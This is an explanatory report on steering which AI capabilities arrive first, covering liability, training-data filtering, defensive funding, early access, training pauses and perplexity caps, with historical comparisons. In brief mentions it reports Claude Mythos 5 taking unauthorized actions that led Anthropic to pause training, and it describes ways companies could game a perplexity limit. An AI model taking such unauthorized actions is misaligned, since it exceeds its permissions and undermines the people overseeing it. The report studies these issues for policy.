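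The implant lawsuits slowed implants relative to other medical devices for roughly a decade. Without the lawsuits, suppliers would very probably have kept selling, because they had done so for 30 years. But the studies do not track a particular implant against a rival treatment, so they cannot show that any treatment overtook another.

The Price-Anderson Act covered every type of reactor, so it did not directly favor light-water reactors over gas-cooled or heavy-water designs. It may have helped them indirectly, because utilities that felt able to order early bought the design that was already ahead. It is unclear how much later they would have ordered without the act, since the government could have built reactors itself, as Britain did, or paid for more demonstration plants. In vaccines, the older whooping-cough vaccine was in use in the United States decades before the safer one, and the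 1986 law mainly helped keep existing products on sale. The safer vaccine reached American infants 15 years after it was introduced in Japan, but that delay does not isolate the law's effect, because American regulators also wanted further trials.

### Liability for AI

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could face the same problem as implants, because many small companies build products on a few large firms' technology. If a small medical-software company went bankrupt after injuring patients, the patients might sue the developer of the AI model it used. The developer might then refuse to serve medical companies at all. Unlike DuPont, however, the developer could also make its own product safer.

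In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to show that an AI system caused their injuries. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU has kept its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Companies are liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A company can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when it sold the product, unless the country has removed that defence.

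The United States has no general federal law on AI liability, so injured people rely mainly on state law. Two Senate bills from 2025 would change this. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish details of how the systems work. In California, since January 2026, defendants cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own.

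Critics of relying on liability argue that nobody can price a kind of harm that has never happened. Insurers normally base premiums on past claims, and there are none for a major AI disaster. Heyes's doubts about reactor premiums apply here too. Since January 2026, some American insurers have been able to avoid the problem by using standard policy terms that exclude harm from generative AI. Courts also cannot make a company pay more than it owns. To a company worth $1 billion, an accident that does $100 billion of damage costs no more than one that does $1 billion, so bankruptcy has the same effect on its choice of design as a legal cap.

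The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases when the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. This would make companies pay for some of the risk while they still have the money, but courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. An error in that estimate would matter less if it affected all designs equally, because steering a company toward the safer of two designs mainly requires that the more dangerous one cost more. But if the estimate were far too high, companies might abandon both.

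## Attempts to choose which AI capabilities come first

Liability makes an AI developer pay only after something has gone wrong, but governments and companies have also tried to influence which abilities AI systems gain and who can use them first. Choosing which abilities come first is hard because one round of training improves many of them together. Removing dangerous material from the training data has had measurable effects, but the effect was small for hacking, where the danger is most pressing. Pauses have probably delayed AI by days or weeks, though they may have let a company finish some protections before training its next model.

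### Why abilities arrive together

Companies train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. A company that improves pretraining therefore gets a model that is better at chemistry, programming and hacking from the same run.

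Reinforcement learning can be more selective, but companies often use it on many subjects at once. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot trained the model jointly on hundreds of kinds of task. Some skills are also hard to separate. For example, a model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's owner fix it or help an attacker exploit it.

Shared training makes the order in which two technologies arrive much harder to reverse. Suppose again that technology A needs 100 units of work and B needs 120, but each now advances by 12 units a year, of which 11 come from general training that improves both. A arrives after 8.3 years and B after 10. If the developer moves all the A-specific work to B, A advances by 11 units a year and B by 13. A still arrives first, after 9.1 years, and B follows about seven weeks later. When A and B were independent, moving less than a twentieth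 of the total effort was enough to put B ahead.

AI capabilities can develop separately to some extent. Government testers found that Kimi K3 lagged American models much more at writing software exploits than it did overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore affect the order in which capabilities arrive by choosing training data and reinforcement learning tasks, and by deciding how much staff and computing power each project gets. They can also decide who gets a finished model first.

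### Leaving hacking out of the training

Moonshot tried the first two of these with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the model in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Anyone can download the model's weights, so Moonshot cannot recall them or check how people use them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's predecessor, K3, had helped government testers develop exploits without objecting. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that extended what AI could do in cyberattacks.

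*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, about five-sixths of the gain it would have made without the cuts. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore came from training on other things, which is good evidence that abilities arrive together. The model was still strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

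K3.1 Pro was also difficult to filter because Moonshot built it by training K3 further. Filtering at that stage could not remove what K3 had already learned.

Attackers could already download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the test than the filtered one, so the cuts did not make any defence arrive before this level of hacking capability. At most, they delayed the release of an open-weight model that solves 90% of the tasks until another company publishes one. Moonshot may also have had reasons beyond safety, since InternetUA reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software.

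Filtering has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text without hazardous biology. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and showed no measured loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on 300 million words and word fragments, at least ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could still use hazardous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. In a separate 2025 experiment, Anthropic cut a model's margin above chance by a third on a test of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, without a significant loss in other subjects.

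One likely reason for the difference is that dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, while hacking builds on programming skills that developers want their models to keep. The filtered biology models were also small by current standards, and a larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining data.

### Paying for defensive uses

A funder can also pay people to develop defensive uses of AI without trying to change how general models are trained. In 2023 DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The prizes totalled $29.5 million, including $4 million for the winner, and the scoring favoured repairing flaws over only finding them.

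In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The finalists' systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11. A task cost about $152 on average, far less than a skilled person would charge.

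The underlying language models improved greatly in that year, so not all of the progress was due to the contest. Google was also developing its own tools, and in 2024 it had used AI to find a real flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. Automatic repair would probably have arrived without the prize. DARPA contributed more clearly by having the finalists publish their systems, which gave tools to maintainers of free software who might not have been able to buy them.

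A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, including undiscovered ones that would remain if people repaired flaws one at a time. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check each proof, so users don't need to trust the model that wrote it. People had written such proofs for only a few important programs because the work was slow. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

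Using AI to prove that software libraries are free of certain flaws is a promising way to change the order in which technologies arrive, even when the underlying abilities arrive together. The skills that help Claude write proofs may also help it find weaknesses, but a library with a sound proof stays protected against the flaws the proof covers, however good attackers become. But the protection is narrow. A proof that a library cannot crash with a certain kind of memory error does not protect against stolen passwords, and every program that uses an unproved library still has that library's flaws.

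Governments have paid for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), but the sums are small. Britain's AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million and had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, partly with money from companies. Another British agency, ARIA, set aside £59 million for a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. The US National Science Foundation and the charity Open Philanthropy started a $20 million programme on safe machine learning in 2023. Together these come to roughly $135 million over several years, whereas Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 alone had cost more than $100 million.

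Companies control far more researchers and computing power than these programmes can pay for. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and set its pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet security conditions before it could return to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such conditions are more useful than a pause of fixed length because they give the people who want to resume work on capabilities a reason to finish the protections.

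Companies can also fail to keep such promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that much.

### Early access for defenders

When an ability helps both attackers and defenders, a developer can try to give it to defenders first. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic again released one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Because both came out on the same day, approved defenders got a more useful version but no head start.

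Other arrangements do provide time. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first. In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. Whether a head start is long enough depends on a simple sum. A flaw is safe from a newly released model only if

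head start > days to find the flaw + days to write the repair + days for users to install it.

Suppose a model takes 5 days to find a software flaw, the software's maintainers take 10 days to repair it, and most users take another 60 days to install the new version, for a total of 75 days. Thirty days of early access would leave those users exposed for another 45. But if attackers must wait for an open-weight model of similar ability, the defenders have longer. Raschka's most recent gap of 93 days would leave 18 days to spare.

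Such a head start doesn't help against attacks like those that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described on 24 November 2026. The centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models, or buying access to other models from illegal resellers. No approval scheme covers the open-weight models, and resale undermines the existing schemes. The centre said that the attacks used familiar methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The defences had arrived, in the sense of first working use, often years earlier, but many organisations had not adopted them.

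The rise in attacks doesn't prove that early access failed. Attacks might have risen faster without it, and it may have prevented some new kinds of attack, but nobody has a comparison group that would settle the question. The rise suggests that wider use of existing protections would do more against present attacks than a few extra weeks with the newest model. Early access matters more for unknown flaws, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government before announcing them in December.

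### Delaying the next model

Several companies have also slowed their own work. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, which it reported in late July 2026. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI was the only leading laboratory to have revealed such a pause before, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

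Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, then called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a general policy of slower capability gains, so that risk prevention has time to keep up. This is the reasoning behind differential technology development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so that it could improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely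 more than a few months apart.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the postponed run can use better methods. For example, if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a sixth every year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 23% more out of the same chips.

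Anthropic has also begun an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using each new leading model for research on more capable ones. In the group's model, this wait has a much larger effect than the six-week delay if the company keeps it up, because it recurs with every new AI model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
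| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for law | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for law | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

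The last two estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. All the estimates are very uncertain because they come from a model of events that have never happened.

They also measure only pace, not order. If Anthropic finishes its security work by January, and would otherwise have finished it after starting the training run, the delay will have put one protection ahead of one dangerous model. This would be a small change of order within one company, but it was the purpose of the delay. It also depends on the delay being real. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

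Lifland welcomes the delay but thinks it is far too short. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei seems to expect that careful domestic choices can achieve most of that risk reduction. They disagree mainly about how much more time alignment research needs, which neither can measure.

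### Limits on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

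Such an agreement needs a common measure. Pachocki suggests perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing blindly among four words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call loss.

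One clear advantage of the measure is that it still registers progress after models have mastered most ordinary tests. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on part of the company's own code. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen seven times as fast since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, models would reach in one year a limit that once looked seven years away.

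In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and companies could manipulate it. A limit on loss would also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

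In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability among open-weight models with the same perplexity still rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies facing a cap would put more effort into the stages of development that the cap did not restrict.

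Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a simple way to cheat the limit. A model that never uses the letter Z gives any word containing it a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite even though the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms without using them, then catch up quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because a flawed limit would slow progress and companies could improve it later.

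A perplexity cap might also change the order of capabilities in an unintended way. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, programming and hacking. If a cap shifted effort to these tasks, those abilities could advance further ahead of the broad understanding that comes from pretraining, including hacking, which is among the abilities people most want to delay.

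Kaplan's figures raise a similar problem for limits on computing power. He credits better algorithms with more of the recent growth in capability than anything else. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credited them with much of the recent gain, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power, or a higher ability with the same amount. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California's law on leading AI models applies above that number, so a rule written to cover the most capable models may miss many of them.

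Some outside researchers give larger training runs more of the credit, but Kaplan says public estimates of the computing power behind Claude have usually been too high. Both companies' figures cover only their own models, so better algorithms may have mattered less elsewhere. Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so controls on chips can slow both algorithmic progress and large training runs.

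### Arguments for steering

The best-known general argument for favouring defence comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as secure software, clean indoor air and vaccines. Buterin argues that where defence is easy, people can stay safe without giving a central authority great power. Many independent groups can also build defences without first agreeing to stop anything. But he does not think this is always enough, and in 2025 he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

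In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz make a different case, based on who gains from an invention. They ask which inventions a government should encourage if it cannot easily compensate the people who lose. Suppose one AI system would earn its owners $120 million and cost workers $20 million, while another would earn its owners $50 million and workers $40 million. The first adds more to total income, $100 million against $90 million. But if a dollar matters twice as much to the workers, the second is worth more, 130 against 80. A government that could redistribute money without waste should choose the first and share the proceeds. The harder it is to redistribute money, the stronger the case for steering. Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering eventually becomes less useful if machines make most labour worth little, and that governments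 then have to rely more on redistribution.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) studies when to use a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Waiting has value because people learn more about the danger. If there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one would cause a disaster in 30% of years, five years without a disaster reduce the chance that it is dangerous to about 4%. The best policy in the model is therefore to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A single rule for every industry helps but is generally not enough, since some uses are riskier than others.

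The two models concern different meanings of arrival: invention and use. Korinek and Stiglitz want to influence what people invent, which is difficult when one training run produces many abilities. Acemoglu and Lensman want to influence where people use an invention. Their approach fits AI better, at least for users who obey the law, because a government could allow an AI model to draft letters this year and keep the same model out of power stations until later.

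Steering toward safety is also difficult because safety research often makes AI more capable. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour, partly to make the systems follow human wishes. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In a 2022 study, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made models better at following instructions and less likely to produce abusive text, but it also helped turn them into ChatGPT, whose popularity drew far more money into the field.

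Supporters can reply that companies would soon have needed some such method anyway, and that a capable model without it would have been more dangerous. Even so, alignment research improves the order only if it speeds up protection more than it speeds up the danger. This objection applies least to work that doesn't make the model more capable, such as removing hazardous biology from training data or guarding the model's weights against theft.

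## Why some levers changed the order and others did not

Attempts to steer AI are too recent to judge by their results, so most of the evidence about what makes a lever work comes from older cases. In the last column of the table, "against" means the lever probably did not change the order.

| Lever | Technologies compared | Arrival affected | Lead | Overall pace | Evidence of a change in order |
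|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy reactor research | light water; gas-graphite and heavy water | wide use in the US | 2 to 6 years between demonstration plants | faster | fair |
| Solar subsidies | solar; other clean power | becoming the cheapest source | unclear | faster | weak |
| Pneumococcal purchase commitment | pneumococcal vaccine; rotavirus vaccine | wide use in poor countries | spread up to 5 years faster | faster | fair |
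| Operation Warp Speed | mRNA vaccines; viral-vector and protein vaccines | none | 11 weeks; 19 months | faster | against |
| Longitude prize | lunar method; sea clock | none | over 30 years in wide use | faster | against |
| DARPA vehicle races | drones; driverless ground vehicles | none | not measured | probably faster | against |
| NIST encryption contest | quantum-resistant encryption; discovery of weaknesses in older encryption | standards and wide use | about 2 years for standards, 1 year for wide use | faster for the defence only | fairly good |
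| Limits on CFCs | substitutes; the worst ozone loss | working use and wide use | about 50 years | faster for substitutes | fairly good |
| Gene-splicing pause | weakened bacteria; wide use of gene splicing | working use | months before the first cloned mammalian gene, 6 years before the first drug | slightly slower | good |
| US stem-cell funding limit | embryonic cells; induced cells | none | 9 years | slower in the US for a few years | against |
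| Encryption export limits | weak web encryption; strong web encryption | wide use abroad | about 5 years | slower | good |
| Satellite export limits | satellites with American parts; satellites without them | none | not measured | unknown | against |
| AI chip controls | American AI; Chinese AI | none | 3 to 8 months | slower in China, unclear worldwide | against |
| Radiation scare | low-dose CT scanning; other scanner improvements | wide use | unknown | faster | fair |
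| Implant lawsuits | other medical devices; implants | none shown | not measured | slower for implants | none |

Seven of these levers probably changed the order in which technologies came into working use or wide use, but none changed which technology people invented first.

### Testing the explanations

The failures rule out some explanations that look convincing from the successes alone, but fifteen cases are too few to show how much each remaining explanation matters.

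A substitute already known on paper is nearly a requirement for changing the order. One existed for CFCs, older encryption and high-dose CT scanning. The weakened bacteria come closest to an exception, because Roy Curtiss proposed them only after the pause had begun, but he was modifying an organism that laboratory researchers knew very well. According to Sandberg, research is most likely to solve a problem when it improves an existing standard technical core, since entirely new tools may come too late or not at all. But a known idea is not enough. Sea clocks and lunar tables were both old ideas when Parliament offered the longitude prize, and the prize didn't put either ahead.

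A clear specification explains less about why some levers changed the order. NIST and Gavi described precisely what they wanted, but so did DARPA and the Longitude Act. A specification does determine the product, including its faults, such as the warming effect of HFCs.

A rule is more likely to change the order if there are few producers and it reaches all of them. A handful of companies made CFCs, and a few browser makers could move hundreds of millions of people to new encryption. The supply of AI chips is also highly concentrated, but Chinese developers could still smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy domestic ones. The American government controlled a large share of stem-cell funding, but when it restricted that funding, states, donors and other countries paid for the research instead.

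Whether a rule also covers a company's rivals therefore seems to matter more than how many producers there are. The CFC treaty made substitutes worth developing because it bound DuPont's competitors too. Such a rule doesn't have to be a law, as the voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 showed.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times and found that an agreement's legal status made little or no difference. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet they have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that restricts exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think states keep to an agreement mainly because they fear an enemy will respond in kind, so each side needs some way to see what the other is doing.

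The encryption export limits are the main exception. They delayed strong encryption abroad for about five years even though they covered only American sellers.

A large early customer changes the order only if it prefers one technology. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and settled on a pressurized-water design. Operation Warp Speed was a much larger customer, but it bought three types of vaccine and sped up all of them.

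Increasing returns help explain how long a change lasts. They may have turned light water's short lead into decades of dominance. But a leading technology can still fall behind if it is banned from sale or its rival gets cheaper. CFCs eventually lost a lead of about 60 years, and the lunar method lost one of more than 30.

Limits on a technology are easier to maintain when demand for it is weak. Refrigerator buyers hardly cared which gas was inside, and in 1974 nobody had a gene-splicing product to sell. But researchers and donors were eager to pursue embryonic stem cell research, and they found ways around the funding limit.

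The levers that changed the order have two things in common, which the seven explanations only partly cover. The favoured technology was nearly ready for use and mainly lacked a buyer or a reason for someone to finish it, and the lever affected it differently from its rival. The longitude commissioners and Warp Speed both paid for rival technologies at the same time, so neither had much chance of changing the order. This pattern comes from these cases, so it needs testing on others.

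### When bans work

Sandberg looked at bans and restrictions on technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons, and found that their success depended mainly on three things.

| | Bans can work when | Bans tend to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | it is large, expensive and visible, or its use is obvious | people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor |
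| Demand | few people or none want the technology | people have strong incentives to get it |
| Control | one body decides and enforces | many regulators, developers or customers are involved |

Bans on human reproductive cloning have held largely because hardly anyone wants it. Many Americans wanted to gamble online, but the government had a convenient way to restrict it through payments. A 2006 law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some gamblers got around the law, but it kept a large American market from developing.

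Some cases fit the conditions badly. The ban on CFCs worked even though dozens of governments had to agree and the chemicals had many uses and customers, though it helped that there were few producers. The pause on gene splicing held for seven months, although the work needed only an ordinary laboratory and scientists were impatient to begin. AI chips go into large, expensive data centres and one government controls the licences, yet smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China. Strong demand for the chips seems to have outweighed the advantage of visible equipment.

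Sandberg counts the export limits on encryption, the fourth case, among the less successful attempts, because code is easy to move across borders. That judgment is right if the aim was to keep strong encryption from determined foreigners, but the limits did delay its wide use abroad. Sandberg accepts that none of the bans was fully effective. The conditions are better at predicting whether a ban can keep a technology away permanently than whether it can usefully delay one for a few years.

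Scharre and Lamberth add that simple rules last longer. States have mostly kept to complete bans, such as the one on lasers designed to blind people permanently, but they abandoned rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack only certain targets. Technical detail also creates loopholes. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released the gas from canisters instead. Nvidia similarly redesigned its chips around the precise limits in the first American rule. For new weapons, Scharre and Lamberth recommend banning a purpose, because nobody can predict the technical details. They also find that complicated rules do better in peacetime than in war, and the ozone treaty, a peacetime agreement, began with a partial cut and a complicated timetable.

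### Speeding one technology or slowing another

One willing funder can speed up a technology, but slowing one down may require everyone who could develop it to hold back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, modelled what happens when any member of a group can act alone. Everyone in the model wants the common good, and each person estimates the value of an action with some random error. If N people each have a chance p of judging the action worthwhile, then

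chance that somebody acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. This happens even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are right on average, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

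The problem reverses when any one person can spoil an action, as when a single developer refuses to join a pause. Using the same errors for five people gives these chances that the action happens:

| True value of the action | One of five is enough, as in funding a project | All five must agree, as in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial (+1) | 99.99% | 42% |
| Harmful (−1) | 58% | 0.01% |

A good protective project is almost certain to find a funder, but a project that only seems protective also finds one more than half the time. A harmful pause almost never happens, but a worthwhile pause also fails more often than not. Real developers may lose money by pausing, which makes agreement less likely than in the table. They also rely on much of the same information, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

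The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped speed up the development of the atomic bomb because of a mistaken judgement. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build one first, so he confided in colleagues, which Bostrom et al. say started Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs, and came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat.

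Mistakes of this kind are hard to undo. HFCs were in wide use by the time governments agreed to phase them down. Restraint can be easier to reverse, as when the NIH relaxed its gene-splicing rules once the bacteria seemed harmless. But it can also keep a technology from improving. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. It argues that regulation and public opposition from about 1970 gave engineers fewer chances to learn to build nuclear plants cheaply and safely. It adds that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good, so a mistaken restriction may have few opponents inside the agency that enforces it.

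Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should share their information, vote, or at least become more cautious as the group grows. In one version of their model, each member of a pair should act only if the estimated benefit is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1. They cite the 1974 gene-splicing pause as a case in which scientists decided together. But the same principle would discourage a lone funder from backing an unpopular defence. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has usually turned out well, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their advice. They reply that people may remember the lone successes better than the failures.

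The essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop an existing technology from spreading, because other countries already know the technology is useful and can copy its design. Still, governments can sometimes slow the spread, as the encryption limits show.

Even an early pause may delay a technology by less time than the pause lasts, because the technology's inputs can keep improving in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers such cases. In the example of technologies A and B, halting A for three years made it arrive in year 13, a year after B. But if better tools let A advance by 14 units a year after the halt instead of 10, it would arrive shortly after year 10, still before B. A pause is therefore more likely to change the order if someone uses the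 time to finish the protection.

### The cases nobody remembers

This history began with famous technology policies, which are mostly successes. Historians and economists are much less likely to study a purchase commitment that produced nothing, so the table probably makes funding and prizes look more effective than they are. Studies that start from a complete set of cases avoid some of this problem. One of them, on the Royal Agricultural Society's prizes, found little sign that the prizes changed the order in which technologies arrived.

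The bias may run the other way for restraint, because people notice the dangerous weapons that exist and forget those that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has been collecting cases of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Maas counts about 160 candidates and says that many need much more analysis. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), his summary of the project, includes these:

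- Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a weapon with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It never left the drawing board.
- Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.
- The United States gave up a plan to keep half a billion copper needles in orbit for radio communication.
- English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

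If the account of the sawmills is right, it suggests that even an imaginary ban can delay a technology. In many other cases, though, the technology may have been impractical or too expensive. Maas gives cost as one reason governments dropped nuclear-powered aircraft. He also suggests that early electric cars declined because American buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored far too little energy for long trips, although weak demand may also have reduced investment in batteries.

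Maas replies that people use this explanation too freely. When a government drops a promising weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume the weapon would never have worked. Often nobody can tell, because the weapon was never finished. It would be reasonable to give most weight to cases where somebody else completed the technology or engineers had a working prototype, but that would shrink the catalogue considerably.

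Maas's more recent essay *No True Scotland* argues against ignoring ancient societies, partly because so much of their technology has vanished. In the second century, the Kushan empire built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, which eventually burned down after lightning strikes. Such societies are useful evidence that technology can develop along different paths, but weaker evidence about whether modern export controls or purchase commitments can determine which path it takes.

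AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only technologies that somebody seemed to have a large incentive to pursue, and names three that the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated benefit forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
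| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | political decisions and local opposition |
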